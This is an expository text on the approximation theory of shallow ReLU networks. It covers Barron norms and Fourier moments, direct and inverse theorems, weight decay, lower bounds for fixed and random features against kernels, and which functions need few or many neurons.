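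With ReLU, we can also multiply w and b by any positive number and divide a by it without changing the neuron's output or size. Or we can make a neuron twice as likely and halve its output weight. E and colleagues use such exchanges to prove that the norm stays the same if we replace the average size with the root-mean-square or largest size. By choosing π well, we can therefore give every neuron the same size ‖f‖. Barron reweighted the waves in his proof in the same way.

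With one input, the norm has a simple description. E and Wojtowytsch show that on [0, 1] it agrees, up to constant factors, with

|f(0)| + |f′(0)| + ∫ |f″(x)| dx,

where a corner contributes its change of slope to the integral. Barron space on an interval therefore consists of the functions whose slope has bounded variation, meaning that its rises and falls have a finite total. In d dimensions, every function in Barron space has slope at most ‖f‖. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning*, prove that its gradient also has bounded variation on every ball, but for d > 1 this condition does not characterise the space.

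### From Fourier moments to weights

Barron's proof built each wave h(z) from steps with weights h′(t) dt. Since ReLU is the integral of the step, integrating by parts once more gives, for z between 0 and r,

h(z) = h(0) + h′(0)z + ∫₀ʳ h″(t) σ(z − t) dt.

The second derivative of a wave is proportional to the square of its frequency, so the relevant Fourier quantity for ReLU is the second moment. Let γ(f) be the integral of |ω|²|f̂(ω)|, made as small as possible by the choice of extension. E and colleagues restate an earlier theorem as

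‖f‖ ≤ 2γ(f) + 2|∇f(0)| + 2|f(0)|,

with |ω| and |∇f(0)| again sums of absolute values. For the Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2), this extension gives a second moment that grows like d² and is about 6,400 for d = 100. E and Wojtowytsch add that the second moment is finite for any function with more than d/2 + 2 square-integrable derivatives. All sufficiently smooth functions therefore belong to Barron space, but the smoothness this argument needs grows with d.

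A finite first moment C_f is not enough. The function

f(x) = sin(13πx)/(26π) + sin(13²πx)/(26²π) + sin(13³πx)/(26³π) + …

appears in Lu and Zhang (2026), *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, as an example about sine activations. Its i-th wave contributes 2⁻ⁱ to the Fourier moment, so C_f is at most 1. Its derivative is the sum of the terms 2⁻ⁱ cos(13ⁱπx), a version of Weierstrass's continuous function that is differentiable nowhere. A function of bounded variation is differentiable almost everywhere, so this derivative does not have bounded variation, and the Barron norm of f is infinite.

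The triangular bump has a finite Barron norm and an infinite C_f, while the Weierstrass example has an infinite Barron norm and a finite C_f. Barron's theorem therefore still applies to the Weierstrass example, and guarantees that m pairs of ReLU neurons, each pair acting as a sigmoid, can approximate it with a mean squared error of at most 4/m on [−1, 1]. The theorem doesn't limit how steep these sigmoids are, whereas the Barron norm counts both their input and output weights.

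### The direct and inverse theorems

In their direct theorem, E and colleagues prove that for every f in Barron space, every width m and every distribution of inputs on the cube, some network of width m has mean squared error at most 3‖f‖²/m and path norm at most 2‖f‖. Its root-mean-square error is therefore at most of order ‖f‖/√m.

The proof again uses random sampling. We choose a π that represents f with neurons of size ‖f‖, draw m neurons from it and average them. No neuron's output exceeds ‖f‖, so by the variance calculation in Barron's proof the expected squared error is at most ‖f‖²/m. Every network sampled this way has path norm exactly ‖f‖. E and colleagues get the slightly larger constants because they work with the average squared size.

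The bound can be as loose as the Fourier one. If s is the number of ones among the d bits, the two neurons in

σ(s − (d − 1)/2) − σ(s − (d + 1)/2)

give the majority function at every corner of the cube, and their total size is 3d. For d = 101, the sampling argument gives a bound of 303²/m, or about 92,000/m, for a function that two neurons represent exactly. As with C_f, a large norm does not show that a large width is necessary.

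Suppose that the networks in a sequence, which may have any widths, all have path norm at most Q and converge at every point of the cube to a continuous function f. Then, by the inverse theorem, f is in Barron space and ‖f‖ ≤ Q.

To prove it, we rescale every neuron so that |w| + |b| = 1. The output weights of each network then form a distribution of positive and negative mass over the possible pairs (w, b), with total mass at most Q. The set of these pairs is closed and bounded, so a compactness theorem gives a subsequence of the distributions that converges to a limit, also with total mass at most Q. For a fixed x, the feature σ(w·x + b) depends continuously on (w, b), so the network outputs along this subsequence converge to the integral of the feature against the limiting distribution, which must equal f(x).

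By the inverse theorem, if ReLU networks approximate a function outside Barron space, such as the Weierstrass example, ever more closely, their path norms must grow without bound. The path norm can grow even if the width stays fixed. For example, two ReLU neurons can form a ramp that approximates a jump, and their weights and path norm grow without bound as the ramp gets steeper.

Together, the two theorems show that the functions with Barron norm at most Q are exactly the continuous functions that networks with path norm at most Q can approximate arbitrarily well. No such pair of theorems holds for C_f and ReLU networks, because the triangular bump is a small ReLU network with infinite C_f. E and colleagues compare their result with classical approximation theory, in which piecewise polynomials approximate a function at a given rate roughly if and only if the function has a corresponding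 number of derivatives.

The comparison is not exact, because the inverse theorem assumes bounded path norms and gives no approximation rates. ReLU networks approximate the Weierstrass example with a root-mean-square error of order 1/√m even though it lies outside the space. Barron space is thus the natural space for two-layer ReLU networks with bounded path norm. Whether this bound is reasonable depends on how people train networks, and the usual penalty on weights is one reason to think it is.

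### Variation norms and Radon transforms

Other authors arrived at nearly the same norm by different routes. Bach writes f as an integral of features against a signed measure on a closed and bounded set of weights. He takes the smallest possible total mass as the norm, which he calls the variation norm, and denotes the resulting space by F₁. If the set consists of the pairs with |w| + |b| = 1, the variation norm for ReLU equals the Barron norm, since rescaling a neuron moves its whole size into the output weight. (Fixing the distribution of the features and penalising squared output weights gives a smaller kernel space, and Barron space is the union of these kernel spaces.)

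*Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) defines the variation norm of f as the smallest t for which f/t lies in the closed convex hull of the features and their negatives. In these terms, Barron's proof shows that f − f(0) has variation norm at most 2rC_f with respect to step functions. Maurey's sampling argument requires only a bound on the variation norm, so it applies to steps, ReLU neurons and cosines.

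Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, leave the biases out of the norm. They scale each w to Euclidean length 1 and minimise the sum of the absolute output weights. For the triangular bump on the whole line, this sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Moving the bump 100 units to the right leaves the sum at 4 but raises the Barron norm from 6 to 404, because the biases become large.

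With one input, each bend in the graph appears as a spike in f″, so the second derivative gives the necessary output weights. With d inputs, the bends lie along hyperplanes. Ongie and colleagues therefore use the Radon transform, which assigns to each hyperplane the integral of f over it. For smooth functions and odd d, the smallest total output weight is proportional to the integral of the absolute value of this transform's (d + 1)-th derivative as the hyperplane moves parallel to itself. For d = 1, a hyperplane is a single point, and the formula reduces to the integral of |f″|. Ongie and colleagues extend the definition to other functions and to even d by duality.

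To get this formula, they also add one linear function v·x to the network without counting it toward the norm. Affine functions, meaning linear functions plus a constant, then have norm zero, so the result is formally a semi-norm, as *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) points out. This semi-norm also concerns exact representation on all of space, not just on a bounded region. *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi and Nowak, 2020) defines a family of such semi-norms for powers of ReLU, and the one for ReLU itself is equivalent to that of Ongie and colleagues.

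| Quantity | What it adds up | Relation to the Barron norm for ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm | Sizes of the neurons in one given network | Never smaller |
| Variation norm | Output weights, with every feature scaled to size 1 | Equal |
| Radon-transform norms | Output weights, with w scaled to length 1 and biases free | Never larger, and zero for affine functions |
| Second Fourier moment | Strength of each wave times its frequency squared | Gives an upper bound, with extra terms for f(0) and the gradient at 0 |
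| Fourier moment C_f | Strength of each wave times its frequency | Either can be infinite while the other is finite |

Papers do not use the names in the table consistently. *Time-Frequency Analysis for Neural Networks* (2025) still uses "Barron space" for functions with a finite weighted integral of the Fourier transform. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch call this class "spectral" and distinguish it from the "representational" Barron space, which is defined by weights. A theorem about Barron functions may therefore concern either class, and the two do not contain the same functions.

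### Why weight decay penalises the norm

In practice, people rarely add a path norm to the loss. A more common choice is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. For a two-layer ReLU network written as a plain sum, with biases left out, the penalty is proportional to

½(a₁² + |w₁|²) + … + ½(aₘ² + |wₘ|²),

where |w| is the Euclidean length. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means,

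½(a² + |w|²) ≥ |a||w|,

with equality exactly when |a| = |w|. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the left side but neither the right side nor the neuron's output. A neuron with a = 8 and |w| = 1/2, for example, has a penalty of about 32. Multiplying w and b by 4 and dividing a by 4 makes both |a| and |w| equal to 2, which lowers the penalty to 4, the value of |a||w|.

At a minimum of the penalised loss, every neuron is balanced in this way, because rescaling an unbalanced neuron would lower the penalty without changing the fit. Minimising the sum of the squared weights is therefore equivalent to minimising the sum of the products |a||w|. Ongie and colleagues conclude that fitting a network of unlimited width with weight decay is the same as fitting a function with a penalty on its smallest total output weight. If the penalty includes the biases, the same argument replaces |a||w| with |a| times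 the square root of |w|² + b². This differs from |a|(|w| + |b|) by at most a factor of √2, so weight decay then penalises the Barron norm up to that factor.

Unlike a sum of squares, the sum of products favours solutions with few active neurons. Parhi and Nowak consider all functions on ℝᵈ with a finite semi-norm and minimise the error on n training samples plus the semi-norm. They prove that one of the minimisers is a ReLU network with fewer than n neurons, plus an affine function. A network of finite width can therefore attain the optimum over infinitely wide networks. Bach has a similar result for the variation norm, with at most n neurons, but warns that one cannot tell from the data in advance which neurons these are.

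These results describe the minimisers of a penalised loss and do not establish whether gradient descent reaches one. They also depend on ReLU's scaling property. With tanh, multiplying w by 4 and dividing a by 4 changes the function, so a network cannot always balance its weights without changing what it computes.

### Activations other than ReLU

Without the scaling property, the size |a|(|w| + |b|) may not define a valid norm. A sigmoid neuron with w = 0 and b = 0 has size zero but outputs the constant a/2, so every constant function would have norm zero. For such activations, E and colleagues use |a|(|w| + |b| + 1) instead and prove a direct theorem under a condition on the activation's second derivative. Averaging this size and averaging its square no longer lead to the same space.

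They prefer this norm to the variation norm for such activations. When the inner weights lie in a bounded set, the variation norm counts only the output weights, so a nearly flat feature adds as much to the norm as a steep one with the same output weight.

Lu and Zhang generalise the construction by replacing |w| + |b| + 1 with φ(|w| + |b|), where φ is any positive, nondecreasing function that grows at least as fast as the activation, up to a constant factor. The generalised norm is the smallest possible average of |a|φ(|w| + |b|). It covers both the weight-based and Fourier norms, using a different activation for each. For ReLU and φ(z) = 1 + z, it agrees with the original Barron norm to within a factor of 2. When complex waves e^(2πiz) replace the activation σ and φ(z) = (1 + z)ˢ, it is equivalent to the Fourier norm with weight (1 + |ω|)ˢ.

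Lu and Zhang prove a direct theorem for the whole family, with an error of order 1/√m. If the activation is smooth and φ grows fast enough, a finite norm also bounds the derivatives of f up to a certain order, and the error in those derivatives is also of order 1/√m.

The inverse half does not hold for every choice of φ. If σ is the sigmoid, the constant φ(z) = 1 satisfies their definition, and the neurons σ(kx) all have norm at most 1. As k grows, these neurons converge in mean square to a step, which lies outside the corresponding space because every function in that space is continuous. A φ that grows with the weights rules out this example because steep neurons then have large norms.

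Lu and Zhang also used the norm as a penalty in experiments on noisy data, with the activation sin(15z) and random targets made of ten Gaussian ridges. With one input and 1,000 neurons, the average relative error in the function values was 2.1% without a penalty and 1.7% with a penalty using φ(z) = 1 + z. The penalty had a much larger effect on derivatives, with the relative error in the fourth derivative falling from about 546 without a penalty to 8.8 with φ(z) = 1 + z and 0.6 with φ(z) = eᶻ.

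With five inputs, the exponential φ did worse than the linear one, with errors of 8.1% against 4.5% in the function values and 0.83 against 0.65 in the fourth derivative. Lu and Zhang suggest that a fast-growing φ restricts a finite network too severely in higher dimensions. But they used the same base penalty strength for every φ, and a faster-growing φ gives a larger penalty for the same weights. Part of the difference may therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than the shape of φ.

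## Why trained features beat fixed ones

If we choose the m features before seeing the target and fit only the readout, the fit is a linear least-squares problem, which is quick to solve and has no bad local minima. But Barron proved in his 1993 paper that when the input has many dimensions, no fixed set of m features can approximate every function in his class as accurately as m features chosen to suit each target.

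### A lower bound for every fixed set of features

Let h₁, …, hₘ be any functions on the unit cube, whether neurons, polynomials or waves, and let the inputs be uniformly distributed. Then some function with C_f at most C has a root-mean-square error of at least

κ (C/d) m^(−1/d)

whatever readout we choose. The constant κ is at least 1/(8πe^(π−1)), or about 1/214.

The squared error of fixed features therefore falls no faster than m^(−2/d) in the worst case, while for adjustable features it falls at least as fast as 1/m. The exponents are equal at d = 2, so the theorem establishes an advantage for d ≥ 3. For d = 20, halving the lower bound on the unsquared error takes about a million times as many fixed features, while halving Barron's upper bound takes four times as many neurons.

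The proof uses the waves cos(2πk·x), where the coordinates of k are nonnegative integers. These waves are orthogonal over the cube, so none of them helps to approximate another. There are also many of them at moderate frequencies. For d = 20, about 30 million vectors k have coordinates that sum to at most 10.

Suppose we have m features and 2m of these waves, each rescaled to have mean square 1. Let g₁, …, gₘ be an orthonormal basis of the space that the features span. The best approximation of a wave e is its projection onto this space, which has squared size

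⟨e, g₁⟩² + … + ⟨e, gₘ⟩².

If we add this up over all 2m waves, each gᵢ contributes at most 1, because the squares of a function's components along orthogonal directions add up to at most its squared size. The total is at most m, so the average over the waves is at most 1/2. So for at least one wave, at least half of the squared size remains as error.

The wave cos(2πk·x), multiplied by C/(2πs), has C_f at most C when s is at least the sum of the coordinates of k. If s is large enough that there are 2m such waves, the worst of them has a root-mean-square error of at least C/(4πs). Barron proves the theorem by estimating how large s must be.

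An adjustable feature layer only has to represent the one wave in the target. For any of the 30 million waves above, k·x varies by at most 10 over the cube, so the wave has at most ten periods. About 100 ReLU neurons with w = k can form a piecewise linear function with ten pieces per period, which stays within 0.05 of the cosine everywhere. A different k requires different neurons, but about 100 are still enough.

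The constant in the theorem is very small. For d = 20 and 15 million fixed features, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.0001C on the worst-case error, while counting the waves directly gives 0.008C. At the same width, the sharper form of Barron's upper bound for adjustable features, C/√m, is about 0.00026C. This form weights each wave by the largest size of ω·x on the cube instead of by |ω|, which removes the radius r, and the lower bounds hold for this measure too. The direct count therefore shows that adjustable features have an advantage at this width, but the formula is too weak to show it. The theorem gives the rate at which the worst-case error falls, not the error on a given task. The worst function depends on the features, and features that miss one wave entirely may still approximate the actual target well.

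Barron adds that fixed features do even worse when C is exponentially large in d. An error of ε over the whole class requires m to be at least (κC/(dε))^d, which then grows faster than exponentially in d.

### Barron space as a union of kernel spaces

Kernel methods use infinitely many fixed features at once. We choose a distribution π over neurons (w, b), scaled so that |w| + |b| = 1, and consider functions of the form

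f(x) = ∫ a(w, b) σ(w·x + b) dπ(w, b),

where we may adjust a but not π. The kernel space of π consists of all such functions for which the average of a² is finite. The square root of the smallest possible average is the norm of f in this space. The kernel itself is

k(x, x′) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b) dπ(w, b),

which measures how similar two inputs are, as judged by the features. With n training examples, the least-squares fit with a penalty on the squared norm is a weighted sum of k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ). Finding it means solving n linear equations, without ever handling the infinitely many features one by one. A cheaper variant draws m features at random from π and fits their readout, and its solution approaches the kernel solution as m grows.

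E and colleagues proved that Barron space is the union of these kernel spaces over all distributions π. Every function in a kernel space has a finite Barron norm because the average of |a| is at most the square root of the average of a². Conversely, every function f in Barron space has a representation in which every neuron has size almost equal to ‖f‖. The average of a² is then finite, so f belongs to the kernel space of the distribution of (w, b) in that representation. The same argument shows that the Barron norm of f is the smallest of its norms in these kernel spaces.

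The sum of two functions from different kernel spaces is also in the union, because it belongs to the kernel space of an equal mixture of the two distributions. But no single π works well for every target. A kernel method fixes π in advance, whereas training the feature layer can move the neurons towards a π for which the target has a small norm, which amounts to choosing a kernel for the target. The identity implies that a suitable kernel exists for every function in Barron space, but it does not show that training will find it.

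### A function of one direction

Bach compared the full space, F₁, with the kernel space F₂ that results from spreading the neurons evenly over a sphere. F₂ is a much smaller subset of F₁ and in general does not contain single neurons.

Suppose we approximate one neuron using only the evenly spread features in a small patch around it. If the patch has probability p, the output weights on it must be about 1/p. The average of |a| is then 1 whatever the patch's size, but the average of a² is 1/p. Each time we halve the width of the patch to get a closer match, p falls by a factor of about 2ᵈ and the F₂ norm grows by a factor of about 2^(d/2), which is about 1,000 for d = 20.

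The same thing happens with any function f(x) = φ(w·x) that varies in only one direction. In F₁, we can place all the neurons along w, so the norm of f is the norm of φ on an interval and does not depend on d. For ReLU, two bounded derivatives of φ make this norm finite. In F₂, the neurons remain spread over all directions, and Bach shows that the smoothness needed grows like d/2. With 20 inputs, some such functions have eleven bounded derivatives and still lie outside F₂. Linear functions with unit weights belong to both spaces, but their norm is at most 2 in F₁ and of order √d in F₂.

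For a target that depends on one unknown direction and has bounded slope, Bach's bound on prediction error falls with the number of samples n like n^(−1/4) in F₁ and like n^(−1/(d+3)) in F₂, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data in F₁ and, for d = 20, about 8 million times as much in F₂.

However, F₂ has efficient algorithms, and Bach found none for F₁. An algorithm could draw random neurons, keep them fixed and penalise the absolute output weights, as the norm of F₁ does. Bach notes that this generally takes exponentially many neurons, since some of them have to be close to the right direction by chance.

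A function outside a kernel space may still be easy to approximate from inside it. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) gives an extreme example using a set of 2ᵈ yes-or-no functions of d bits. Representing all of them exactly with one set of features requires exponentially many features in a power of d. Yet for each function, on the order of d⁴/ε randomly drawn features are enough, on average, to classify all but a fraction ε of the inputs correctly. A convincing case against fixed features therefore has to rule out approximation as well as exact representation.

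### Random features and a single neuron

Random features are inefficient even for linear functions. Suppose the target is w·x with |w| = 1, the inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and we approximate the target by combining r ≤ d linear functions with random directions. These directions span an r-dimensional subspace, and projecting w onto it keeps on average only a fraction r/d of its squared length. With d = 100 and r = 50, the best combination therefore has a mean squared error of about 1/2, while one trained linear feature represents the target exactly.

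Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a far stronger result for a single ReLU neuron, σ(w·x + b). The inputs are again standard Gaussian, |w| = d³, and b is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size. The random features can be almost any functions, including deep networks with random weights, as long as their distribution does not depend on the target and their root-mean-square size is not exponentially large. If a combination of r such features has a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then with high probability

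r × (largest output weight) ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. So either the number of features or the size of their weights must be exponential in d. For features that start with a random linear map, as in an ordinary network at initialisation, this holds for every direction of w. For features of any other kind, it holds for at least one w.

The proof combines about 6d² ReLU neurons that all point in the same direction into a triangle wave. If the direction is random and |w| = d, the wave's squared correlation with any fixed function is, on average, exponentially small in d. Fixed features with moderate weights therefore cannot approximate the wave. If they could approximate each of its neurons accurately enough, combining those approximations would approximate the wave, so there must be at least one neuron they cannot approximate that accurately.

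This theorem is more informative than Barron's lower bound in one respect, because its hard target is a single neuron rather than the worst member of a large class. Yehudai and Shamir point out that gradient methods can learn single neurons with Gaussian inputs, although most of the results they cite leave out the bias term.

However, the theorem requires extremely accurate approximation. The proof adds up the errors of about 6d² neurons, so each neuron has to be approximated very closely, and the large weights compensate for this by magnifying the error. Dividing everything by d³ turns the target into a neuron with |w| = 1 and the permitted error into 1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 100. The theorem does not rule out a rough approximation of a neuron with ordinary weights.

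*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) makes it possible to estimate how well fixed random features can approximate a target. When the inputs are spread evenly over all directions and their dimension d is large, between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) random features capture the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can express, and practically nothing more. For example, a ReLU neuron with |w| = 1 and b = 0 has a mean square of 0.5. The best quadratic polynomial approximates it with a mean squared error of 0.011, and the best polynomial of degree four reduces the error to 0.005. For d = 100, random features need on the order of 10⁴ features to match the quadratic and 10⁸ to match the polynomial of degree four. A moderate number of fixed features therefore gives a fair approximation, but each further improvement multiplies the number required by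 a power of d.

Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the size of the output weights was unnecessary. Kamath and colleagues later strengthened the lower bound and settled an open question from the earlier paper. They also explain why such results concern the squared error. Proving a comparably strong bound for classification mistakes by the same technique would resolve a long-standing question in circuit complexity, so it is probably much harder.

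### When kernels do nearly as well

In practice, kernel methods have matched neural networks on several image-classification tasks, which seems hard to reconcile with these lower bounds. Ghorbani and colleagues trace the difference to the distribution of the inputs. In their model, the target depends only on the projection of x onto a subspace of dimension d₀, much smaller than d. The inputs have variance v per coordinate inside this subspace and variance 1 outside it. What matters for kernels is then the effective dimension

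d_eff = max(d₀, d/v).

Random features now need between d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1) neurons to capture the degree-ℓ part of the target, and a kernel method needs a number of samples in the same range.

Ignoring constants, fitting a quadratic target with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16 takes about a million random features when v = 1, because the inputs vary equally in every direction and d_eff is 1,024. When v = 8, d_eff falls to 128 and the number of features to about 16,000. Once v reaches 64, d_eff is 16 and a few hundred features are enough, as they would be if the kernel method were restricted to the relevant subspace. Even a kernel that treats all directions alike responds mainly to the directions in which the inputs vary most, and here those directions determine the target.

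Trained features do not depend on this coincidence. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that d₀ governs how many neurons are sufficient for a network, for every v, because all the neurons' weight vectors can lie in the relevant subspace. The gap between networks and kernels is therefore widest when v = 1 and shrinks as v approaches d/d₀.

The researchers tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. On the original pictures, a two-layer network of width 4,096, a model with 321,126 random features and several kernel methods had comparable accuracy. They then added noise to the high-frequency components (the fine detail) of the training and test pictures. This noise carries little information about the category but makes the inputs vary more evenly in all directions. The accuracy of the fixed-feature methods fell rapidly, while that of the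 trained network fell much less. Replacing the low-frequency components, which matter most for the label, with noise had a similar effect on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs.

In experiments with artificial data, the trained network's error on new inputs also grew as v decreased, though more slowly than the kernel's. The theorem cannot explain this, since it concerns the best network of a given width, whose error does not depend on v. The cause must lie in training with limited data, but Ghorbani and colleagues left the question open.

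### Where to put the neurons

If training the feature layer means choosing a distribution of neurons, one can ask which distribution is best for a given target. Welper (2026), in *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*, answers this for networks whose neurons we draw at random. Write the target as

f(x) = ∫ σ_w(x) φ(w) dw,

where σ_w is the neuron with weights and bias w, and φ can be positive or negative. Many densities π can serve for the drawing, provided that each neuron gets output weight φ(w)/π(w) to compensate for how often it occurs. By the variance calculation in Barron's proof, the average of m neurons drawn from π has expected squared error

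(1/m) [∫ ‖σ_w‖² φ(w)²/π(w) dw − ‖f‖²],

where ‖σ_w‖ is the root-mean-square output of the neuron.

An infinitely wide network reproduces f exactly under any of these densities, but at finite width the error can vary enormously from one density to another. The integral is smallest when π(w) is proportional to ‖σ_w‖|φ(w)|, so that every neuron we draw contributes a term of the same size. Welper calls this condition equidistribution. The expected error is a convex function of π, so every local minimum is a global one.

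With one input x between 0 and 1, we can use the neurons σ(x − w), each of which bends at x = w. A weighted sum of them is piecewise linear. Numerical analysts call such a function a linear spline and its bends knots. Since φ is then the second derivative of f, the best density of knots is proportional to ‖σ_w‖|f″(w)|. This puts most knots where f curves sharply. The factor ‖σ_w‖ shifts them somewhat to the left, because a neuron with a smaller w affects more of the interval.

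Welper's example is |x − 1/2|^α with α between 1 and 1.5, whose second derivative goes to infinity at the midpoint. For α = 1.25, the best density puts about 30% of the knots in the middle 1% of the interval. Uniform sampling puts 1% there, and the few neurons with knots very close to the midpoint get such large output weights that the expected squared error is infinite.

This failure comes partly from the prescribed output weights. After refitting those weights, m evenly spaced knots approximate the same function with a root-mean-square error of order m^(−1.75), much better than the m^(−1/2) that the sampling argument guarantees even for the best density. Fixed knots are therefore adequate on an interval. With many inputs, the neurons have to cover directions as well as positions, and covering them evenly takes exponentially many neurons. The density then has to concentrate on the few directions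 in which the target varies.

The ideal output weights φ/π are unknown in practice, because computing them requires a formula for the target. Welper replaces them with weights from least-squares fits of networks of width M, averaged over the random choice of the other neurons. Local minimisers of the modified error satisfy equidistribution up to two correction terms. Welper expects these terms to be small when M is much larger than m, but this estimate requires an additional assumption about the fitted weights. Gradient descent on the modified error resembles dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step.

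In a preliminary experiment, Welper trained ReLU networks with 16 to 256 neurons to fit f(x, y) = x² on a square from 100 samples. Since the function doesn't depend on y, the input weights should ideally all point along the x-axis. With dropout, many of them did, and some neurons made contributions of roughly equal size while the rest were practically inactive. Without dropout, the weights pointed in many directions, but the networks fit the function more accurately. Welper attributes the lower accuracy with dropout to the fact that removing neurons disrupts the output weights.

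## Which functions are cheap and which need depth

Barron's theorem and the direct theorem give an error of order 1/m for every function they cover. Functions that need few neurons therefore differ from those that need many in the constant, C_f or the Barron norm. As d grows, this constant can stay fixed, grow like a power of d or grow exponentially, and for some functions it is infinite.

### Functions that stay cheap in high dimensions

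A function of one direction, g(a·x) with |a| = 1, has the same C_f as the one-variable function g, since all its waves point along a. The parity of d bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise, is such a function because it depends only on their sum. Parity changes whenever a single bit changes, and Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot compute it. But Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, give a two-layer network with d + 1 step neurons that computes it exactly. Written as waves, parity is 1/2 − cos(π(x₁ + … + x_d))/2, so C_f is π√d/2, or about 16 for d = 100.

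The C_f of a sum is at most the sum of the individual values, so a function that adds terms in a few directions has a small C_f if each term does. Functions of a few variables are also easy to approximate. Welper (2026), in *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, notes that if f depends on only d′ combinations of its inputs, about (d′ + 3)/2 square-integrable derivatives put it in Barron space. For d′ = 3 that is three derivatives, whether there are 10 inputs or 1,000. By the same condition, a general function of 100 inputs needs more than 51.

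E and Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Some Observations on High-Dimensional Partial Differential Equations with Barron Data*, object that the Fourier moment excludes functions that ignore some of their inputs. Such functions do not decay at infinity, so they have no ordinary Fourier transform and their moment is infinite. Barron's definition avoids this by allowing all the frequencies to lie in a subspace, as they do for a function that varies in only one direction.

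Positive definite functions form another large class, and their C_f usually grows only like √d. A function f is positive definite if, for any choice of points, the matrix with entries f(xᵢ − xⱼ) has no negative eigenvalues. The Gaussian is an example, as are the covariance functions of random fields. By a theorem of Bochner, a continuous function is positive definite exactly when it is a sum of waves with no negative strengths. All the waves then peak together at x = 0. Their strengths add up to f(0), and their strengths times |ω|² add up to −∇²f(0), where ∇²f is the sum of the d second derivatives. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

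C_f ≤ √(−f(0)∇²f(0)).

Barron noted that this bound depends only on f's behavior at a single point. If each second derivative at that point is moderate in size, the bound grows like √d.

He also gives polynomial bounds for some functions of bits, using the form of his constant that weights each wave by the largest value of |ω·x| on the cube. This constant is at most πkd for a decision tree with k nodes, and at most 2πd(d + 1) for the function that indicates which of two d-bit integers is larger.

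Some classes have width bounds that are polynomial in the dimension d only when the error ε is fixed. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Barron Space Representations for Elliptic PDEs with Homogeneous Boundary Conditions*, study elliptic differential equations, which describe steady states such as the temperature in a constantly heated body. If the coefficients and the source term have moderate Barron norms of the Fourier type, a two-layer network of width of order d^(C|log ε|) approximates the solution and its first derivatives with error ε. The proof solves the equation iteratively in about |log ε| steps, each of which may multiply the norm by a factor of order d².

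At any fixed accuracy ε, this width is polynomial in d, but the power can be large. For one explicit class of equations, Chen and Huang bound the width by 2d^(11|log ε|). With ε = 0.1, the power is about 25, and the bound is smaller than a grid's ε^(−d) only when d is about 42 or more.

### Why smooth enough does not mean affordable

Barron proved that C_f is finite on any bounded region for every function with ⌊d/2⌋ + 2 continuous derivatives, which is 12 derivatives for d = 20. He wrote |ω||f̂(ω)| as a product of two factors and applied the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. One factor depends only on ω and is square-integrable. The integral of the other factor's square is a weighted sum of squared partial derivatives of f. A function of 20 variables has about 141 million partial derivatives of order 12, so this sum can be very large even if each derivative is modest.

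A random function of bits can require an enormous number of neurons even though its Barron norm is finite. Suppose we assign 1 or −1 to each of the 2ᵈ corners of the cube by tossing a coin. A weighted sum of the 2ᵈ waves whose frequencies have coordinates 0 or π can reproduce these values exactly. This sum is infinitely differentiable, so both C_f and the Barron norm are finite on the cube. But any network with an error below 1 at every corner must encode all the coin tosses, which for d = 100 is about 10³⁰ bits. With 32-bit weights, that takes roughly 4 × 10²⁶ neurons.

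Each wave in this sum typically has a strength of about 2^(−d/2), which is negligible on its own. For d = 100, the strengths add up to about 10¹⁵, but the waves cancel almost completely at every corner. The waves of a positive definite function all add up at x = 0, so a large total strength always produces a large value there.

Products can also have a large C_f, for a similar reason. Let A be the total strength of a function's waves. When we multiply two functions, the product's A is at most A₁A₂, and Barron's rule bounds its C_f by A₁C₂ + A₂C₁. A product of d factors, each with the same A and C, therefore has C_f at most dA^(d−1)C. If A = 1, as for cosines and Gaussians of height 1, this bound grows only linearly in d. If A = 1.2 and d = 100, the bound is about 7 billion times C.

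Most radial functions, which depend only on |x|, also appear to be hard for two-layer networks to approximate. Their Fourier waves spread evenly over all directions, and C_f is proportional to the integral of rᵈ times the strength at frequency r. Barron took the factor rᵈ as a sign that C_f is typically exponential in d, with the Gaussian as an exception. Another exception is 1/√(1 + |x|²). E and Wojtowytsch prove that its Barron norm is at most of order √d. This function is the average, over standard normal vectors v, of exp(−(v·x)²/2), which varies only along the direction of v.

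Barron also suggested a remedy, which is to supply the squares x₁², …, x_d² as extra inputs. Then |x|² is a linear function of the inputs, so every radial function becomes a function of one direction, and its C_f is a one-dimensional integral, up to a factor of √d. A network with a second hidden layer can compute the squares itself.

### Flat kinks and curved kinks

For functions that are not smooth, the position of the kinks, the points where the function is continuous but not differentiable, can already exclude them from Barron space. The structure theorem of E and Wojtowytsch states that every Barron function is a sum

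f = f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + …,

where f₀ has a continuous gradient and each further term has kinks only along one flat piece. The piece can be a point, a line, a plane or any higher-dimensional flat subspace up to a hyperplane. There may be infinitely many pieces, but only countably many.

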